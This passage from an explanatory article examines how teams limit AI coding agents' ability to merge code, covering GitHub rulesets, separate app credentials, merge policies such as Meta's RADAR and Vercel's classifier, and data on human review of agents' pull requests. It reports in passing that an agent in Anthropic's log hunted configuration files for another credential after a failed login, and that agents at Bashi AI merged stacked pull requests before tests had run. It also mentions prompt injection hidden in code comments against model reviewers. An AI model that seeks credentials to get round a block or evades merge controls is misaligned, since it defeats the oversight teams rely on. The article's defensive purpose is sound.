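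Many tasks need some network access, and limiting hosts is cruder than limiting permissions. OpenAI (2026) runs Codex internally with lists of allowed and blocked sites and a prompt for unfamiliar ones, and its employees can't override these settings. If a team allows `api.github.com` so that the agent can read pull requests, the same address also accepts merges. Allowing only `github.com` would block `gh pr merge`, which uses the API address, but the agent could still run `git push` over HTTPS directly to `main`, unless the server refuses.

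### Making the saved merge rule harmless

The rewritten settings file from earlier asks before each merge, but somebody may still click "don't ask again" in another session or work in a mode without prompts. The following setup would make an accidental `Bash(gh pr merge *)` harmless on `main`:

1. The agent uses a GitHub App with access to this repository only. The app has write permission for "Contents" and "Pull requests", but not for "Administration" or "Workflows".
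2. A ruleset called `people-only` covers all branches except those matching `agent/**/*`. It restricts creating, updating and deleting branches, and it exempts a team that consists of people.
3. A ruleset called `main-gate` covers `main` and exempts nobody. It requires a pull request, a code owner's approval and a passing `test` check from the team's testing app, and it dismisses stale approvals.
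4. A ruleset for tags lets only people create the tags that start a release.

The pattern needs the double asterisk. In GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, a single asterisk doesn't match a slash, so `agent/*` would cover `agent/invoice-date` but not `agent/invoice/date`. The `CODEOWNERS` file can be two lines long:

```text
*           @example/developers
/.github/   @example/leads
```

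Both teams contain only people. GitHub applies the last matching line, so the leads own the scripted jobs. They also own the `CODEOWNERS` file if the team keeps it in that folder.

If the agent tries to run `gh pr merge 412`, the saved rule lets the harness run it without a prompt, but GitHub refuses the merge because `people-only` doesn't exempt the app. A direct push to `main` fails for the same reason. If the agent approves a colleague's pull request, GitHub records the approval under the app's name, and `main-gate` still requires approval from a code owner.

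This works only if the agent has no other credential. On most developers' machines, `gh` uses the developer's login, and an MCP server has a separate token that may also belong to the developer. An agent that gets an error might look for another credential, like the one in Anthropic's log that searched configuration files after a failed login. It is safer to run the agent in a container, or under a separate account on the machine, with only the app's token available.

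Some actions remain exposed:

- The agent can merge, force push and delete anything under `agent/`. It could combine a stack of pull requests before their tests had run, as happened at Bashi AI, though the combined change would still have to pass `main-gate`. If several agents share the app, they can also overwrite each other's branches.
- Pushing to an `agent/` branch starts the tests. If those jobs hold secrets, code that the agent wrote can read them.
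- The app can post comments. A bot that reacts to `/merge` or `atlantis apply` uses its own credentials, so the team has to set it to ignore the app's comments. If the bot merges, it also needs an exemption from `people-only`, which opens a second route to `main`.
- Package registries, databases and cloud storage aren't covered by GitHub's rules and need limits of their own.

Extending the approval and test rules to the `agent/` branches probably isn't worth the trouble for most teams. The agent would then need a person's approval for each intermediate merge, and customers receive only what reaches `main`.

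### Costs and untested parts

The setup takes perhaps an afternoon for someone who knows GitHub well, and longer for a team with many repositories. Rulesets are free for public repositories but need a paid plan for private ones. A merge queue for a private repository requires GitHub Enterprise Cloud, and the team has to change its test jobs so they report results to the queue (GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*). Each app has a private key that somebody must store safely and replace from time to time, so a company with separate agents for building, reviewing and releasing has three keys to manage.

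Releases also get slower. If a person had needed to give each of the 71 approvals that agents submitted at Bashi AI, the team would have had about seven more pull requests to approve on each of the ten working days in the enforced period. At a guess of five minutes each, that is 35 minutes a day for a team of three. Dismissing stale approvals adds more requests, often for little benefit. One of the engineers told Manji that re-approving a pull request after a branch update that didn't alter its changes took "close to zero effort", so the second approval may not involve much checking.

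An urgent fix may have to wait until a code owner is available. A team can prepare by adding one administrator account, which no agent uses, to the bypass list of `main-gate`. An ordinary bypass is better than an exemption because the audit log will show each use.

Only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist was in place during the study. The merge scripts read the required check on the head commit instead of a combined status. Proposals that were still untested when the study appeared include separate agent identities, code owners who are all people, approval of the latest push by someone other than whoever pushed it, and rules for intermediate branches. The team had prepared its tests for a merge queue but hadn't turned the queue on.

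There is better evidence that GitHub enforces the rules a team sets, though it comes from two small cases. Every merge into `main` at Bashi AI met the approval and test conditions while enforcement stayed on, and no agent merged in Grazier's repository in the weeks after the server began refusing. Neither case shows how often agents with their own identity would look for a way around the rules, or how carefully people would review once every approval had to come from a person.

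## When merging without a person may be justified

A team as small as Bashi AI's could have a person approve every merge, but some companies merge too many changes for that. Anthropic (2026) reported merging over 30,000 code changes a day as of September, up from around 2,500 in May. At five minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 people.

The September figure may be closer to a peak than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day early in the month and a maximum of 30,401 on the 9th. The chart doesn't show how many of the changes a person read, but even 17,000 a day is more than most engineering departments could read carefully.

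A company that has reason to let agents merge without asking can use a merge policy instead of `Bash(gh pr merge *)`, which allows every merge, whether it corrects a typo or migrates a database. The policy checks each change, including the files it touches, its test results and where it came from. It can then allow one pull request, hold back another, and record why.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a policy of this kind. Vercel, which hosts websites, has a model rate the risk of each pull request. The model must quote lines from the change, then give its reason, then choose a rating. In Vercel's example, the record contains the line that sets a new text colour, the reason "CSS-only theme changes" and the rating LOW. Unlike the agents' approvals at Bashi AI, this record includes a reason that an auditor can check against the change.

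### How Meta decides

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a merge policy. It describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Meta built RADAR because human reviewers couldn't keep up. Over a year, changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of agents, and the average change more than doubled in length. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

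RADAR's conditions depend on the source of the change:

| Source | Conditions for merging without a reviewer | What people still do |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Script without a language model | People have approved the script | Approve each script once |
| Script that uses a language model | Low risk score; the reviewing model finds no risk | Review what fails |
| Agent following a saved prompt | The same, plus 60 days without an incident, few reverts or rejections, and a daily limit | Review what fails |
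| Employee | Risk score among the safest 5% by default; the reviewing model approves; the author has a suitable role and on-call duty | The author decides whether to merge; a colleague reviews afterwards unless stricter checks waive it |

The risk score comes from a machine-learning model that predicts which changes will cause a production incident. The safest 50% of changes can qualify for agents with a good record, and the safest 20% can qualify for others. The reviewing model then checks the code for safe kinds of change, such as new tests or the removal of unused code, and for dangers, such as logic errors and security holes. It approves the change only if it finds no danger and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

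Some code always goes to a person for review, including open-source code and code covered by SOX, the US law on financial reporting. After RADAR approves an agent's change, the change waits for a set time before merging so that a person can still reject it. Each part of the company can adjust the thresholds. One has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the reviewing model.

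The first row of the table is a standing permission, but a reasonable one. A script without a language model makes the same transformation every time, so people know in advance what they are approving. People who give an agent standing permission to run `gh pr merge` don't know what it will merge.

The saved prompts in the third row also differ from a saved rule in that they can lose their permission automatically. If a prompt's changes start causing incidents, RADAR stops merging them, even if another prompt that makes identical changes still has a good record.

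RADAR would probably have sent the invoice fix to a person, since it changes how the business calculates dates and includes a migration.

### What the safety figures show

Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. This is weak evidence that those changes didn't need a human reviewer, because RADAR selects for safe changes.

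A rough calculation shows how much a risk score can separate riskier changes from safer ones before any review. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then have 6 times the average incident rate (60/10), and the rest have 0.44 times (40/90), so a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. RADAR's thresholds are stricter than those in this example.

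The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't merge itself. The figures show that Meta can merge hundreds of thousands of selected changes this way with few incidents, but not whether human reviewers would have prevented those incidents.

Vercel's comparison is more relevant to a team because both groups consisted of low-risk changes. Vercel reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that were still reviewed. Its upper estimate for the revert rate of unreviewed changes is 0.6%, which suggests that any harm from skipping review was small. The result is not evidence that skipping review is safer, because if review made no difference, chance alone would put both reverts in the reviewed group about one time in five.

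Those changes also took a median of half an hour to merge, compared with 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. These are the company's own figures for changes its classifier labeled harmless, so a team can't use them to predict what would happen if it skipped review for a change to payments.

### Narrower and broader policies

In a playbook from May, PyTorch (2026) proposes a more restricted, open-source reimplementation of RADAR. Like Meta's system, it would assess the risk of each change, but it would approve changes only from maintainers who can already approve changes to the same files. Those maintainers could merge low-risk changes without waiting for a colleague, and changes from everyone else would still need a human reviewer.

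The playbook also keeps unreviewed AI-written code out of the main PyTorch repository. It allows such code in separate experimental packages, but a person must answer for the code and review its overall design, and the code should pass an AI review. The maintainers are willing to consider an exception for code whose output a separate program can verify, if people have reviewed the verifier.

GitHub leaves more of the policy to the customer. Since September, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals a repository requires. Copilot reads the change and judges whether it is ready, and a new commit cancels its approval. Administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A team could allow it for documentation and require a person's approval for everything else. If the team allows it everywhere and requires only one approval,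 Copilot's approval and a saved merge rule may be enough to merge an agent's change into `main`.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes much further and proposes that agents' approval be sufficient for most bug fixes, small features, library updates and refactoring. Before each merge, the agents would produce test coverage figures, security scans, style reports and a record of their reasoning. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. The invoice fix could belong to either group, since it is a bug fix that includes a migration.

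Monperrus argues that having people review everything agents write slows the team down without giving it much assurance. The queue grows as agents get faster, and reviewers approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass. This fits the evidence on tired reviewers. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* similarly reports that human review was a weaker baseline than most of the company had assumed.

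The claim that agents already do better is less well supported. Monperrus presents no new data and relies partly on SWE-bench, which measures whether agents can fix reported bugs, not whether they can notice unreported faults in someone else's change. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but Claude Code's classifier gave different verdicts on the same actions. The classifier decides whether to approve actions rather than reviewing code, but both tasks depend on a model's judgement.

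### The case for a human decision

Monperrus partly accepts the objection about accountability. When a colleague approves a change, the team knows whom to ask about it later. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar position among open-source projects, whose policies generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability.

A company could partly meet this need by making a named person responsible for the policy. That person could explain why RADAR's threshold is 50% rather than 20%, but probably not why a particular change was a good idea, which is what a customer with a wrong invoice would ask.

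A second objection is that the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it may share blind spots. Suppose the agent assumes that every invoice should use the date in London. It writes the fix and the tests on that assumption, and a reviewer from the same model family may not flag it. This is a practical concern because GitHub now lets Copilot automatically review pull requests that its own cloud agent wrote (GitHub, 2026).

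Monperrus suggests requiring several independent reviewers to agree, possibly using different models. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same faults as the first. Intercom divides the review among sub-agents, with one checking whether the change matches its stated purpose, another its safety and another its logic. This makes the review more thorough, but sub-agents that run on the same model may still make the same mistakes.

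Model reviewers are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which an outsider could hide in a code comment or variable name. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this. RADAR's exclusion of open-source code and PyTorch's restriction to maintainers reduce the risk by keeping most strangers' changes away from automatic approval.

Finally, some reasons not to merge aren't in the repository, such as an accounting team that isn't ready for the new invoice dates. In an earlier article on Copilot reviews, GitHub listed architectural trade-offs and the question "Should we even build this?" among the tasks that remain for people. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines won't know about the accounting team either, which is a reason to ask someone who would know rather than just any colleague.

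### How often people review agents' changes

A human decision protects `main` only if somebody makes it. Duma and colleagues' dataset includes pull requests that never merged, so it measures how often people review, not how much unreviewed code gets in. Their counts give these shares:

| Pull requests | No recorded review | Reviewed only by agents | Reviewed by at least one person |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
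| By agents, all repositories | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| By agents, repositories that also have human pull requests in the sample | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| By people, the same repositories | 35% | 35% | 31% |

Only 16% of agents' pull requests got any human review. But in repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed agents' work about as often as each other's. The overall figure is therefore probably low largely because of where agents work, such as small projects where nobody reviews anything.

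The reviews themselves differed more. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests in those repositories were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on human pull requests. The other comments include both detailed criticism and a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) has a similar result for merged changes. In an average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's were merged without human review. But only about a quarter of agents' pull requests involved anyone besides the person who started the agent. That person knows what they asked for but isn't the independent reviewer that an approval rule usually assumes.

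### Later fixes to merged changes

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined what happened after merging to 6,774 agent pull requests from popular public repositories, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. A later pull request counted as a possible fix if it merged within 30 days, was labelled a fix and changed at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether it repaired the agent's change. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 90% of the fixes the model had identified were genuine.

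The comparison with people covered 2,012 agent merges and 4,063 human merges from the same period. Fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' merges and 2.34% of the people's, a difference of about 13 per thousand. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the odds could be only slightly higher or more than double.

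The study gives good evidence that agents' merges needed more repairs in those repositories in 2025. The ratio may have changed since then. It could be lower because current models are much stronger, or higher if people now give agents harder work.

It doesn't show that a human reviewer would have caught the faults. Some may have been invisible until somebody used the software. Agents may also have worked on different kinds of tasks, or made small repairs that a busy developer would have left alone. The same agent that wrote the original change opened 70% of the fixes.

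The study's figures don't isolate the effect of review. Across all repositories, changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a repository, the pattern reversed, and changes with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, probably because reviewers commented more on changes that were already troublesome.

The number of commits may be more useful for a merge policy. Within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. A team could send a change to a person after, say, its tenth commit, although that threshold would need testing.

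### Whether people catch what models miss

The two sides disagree mainly about what a human reviewer adds once a model has checked the change. Most published figures don't measure this. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45% of pull requests with only AI reviews were merged, compared with 68% of those with only human reviews, and that the AI comments were often noise. This is reason to doubt that those comments are useful, but a merge rate doesn't count missed faults. The rate for AI reviews may also be lower because people left the less promising pull requests to the AI reviewers.

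Human approval sometimes seems to depend on who is asking. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes an agent's proposal to delete two lines from crewAI, a framework for building agents. The pull request stalled without approval. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion. A colleague approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. Two other fixes in the project followed the same pattern. The reviewers may have had good reasons to trust a colleague's judgement.

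Vercel had one rollback connected to an incident during its experiment. Its classifier had rated the change high-risk, but a person reviewed, approved and merged it. Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that experts examined the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". Neither observation is much evidence of the value of review in general, because a fault that a reviewer catches never becomes an incident.

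A randomized trial could provide stronger evidence. After the automated checks, a company would randomly assign half of the qualifying changes to human review and merge the rest without it, then compare reverts and incidents. If reverts are as rare as in Vercel's reviewed group, about 0.4%, the trial would need roughly 12,000 changes in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.4% and 0.2%. That is a lot for most companies, but RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day.

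### Merge or deployment as the point of no return

The other disagreement is about when a mistake becomes harmful. People who favour automatic merging often assume that more checks follow the merge. Meta, for example, releases changes in stages, starting with a small part of its systems, and engineers watch for problems and can roll back quickly. A bad merge may then affect few users, or none if a test catches it first.

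In the study of merged pull requests, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. A company that waited a week between merging and releasing might therefore repair some faults before customers encountered them. It wouldn't get the full benefit, because people often find a fault only by using the released software.

At the company with the invoice bug, a merge goes straight to customers, so there is no later stage at which anyone could catch the error. RADAR's conditions wouldn't be enough there, even if the team could copy them exactly, because part of RADAR's safety comes from what happens after the merge.

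The company could separate merging from releasing, so that merging only adds code to `main` and a person approves each release. One approval might then cover forty merges, leaving the person less time to review each. That is reasonable for tests and help pages. For a migration, the person should probably still review the individual change, since rolling back the release won't undo the migration.
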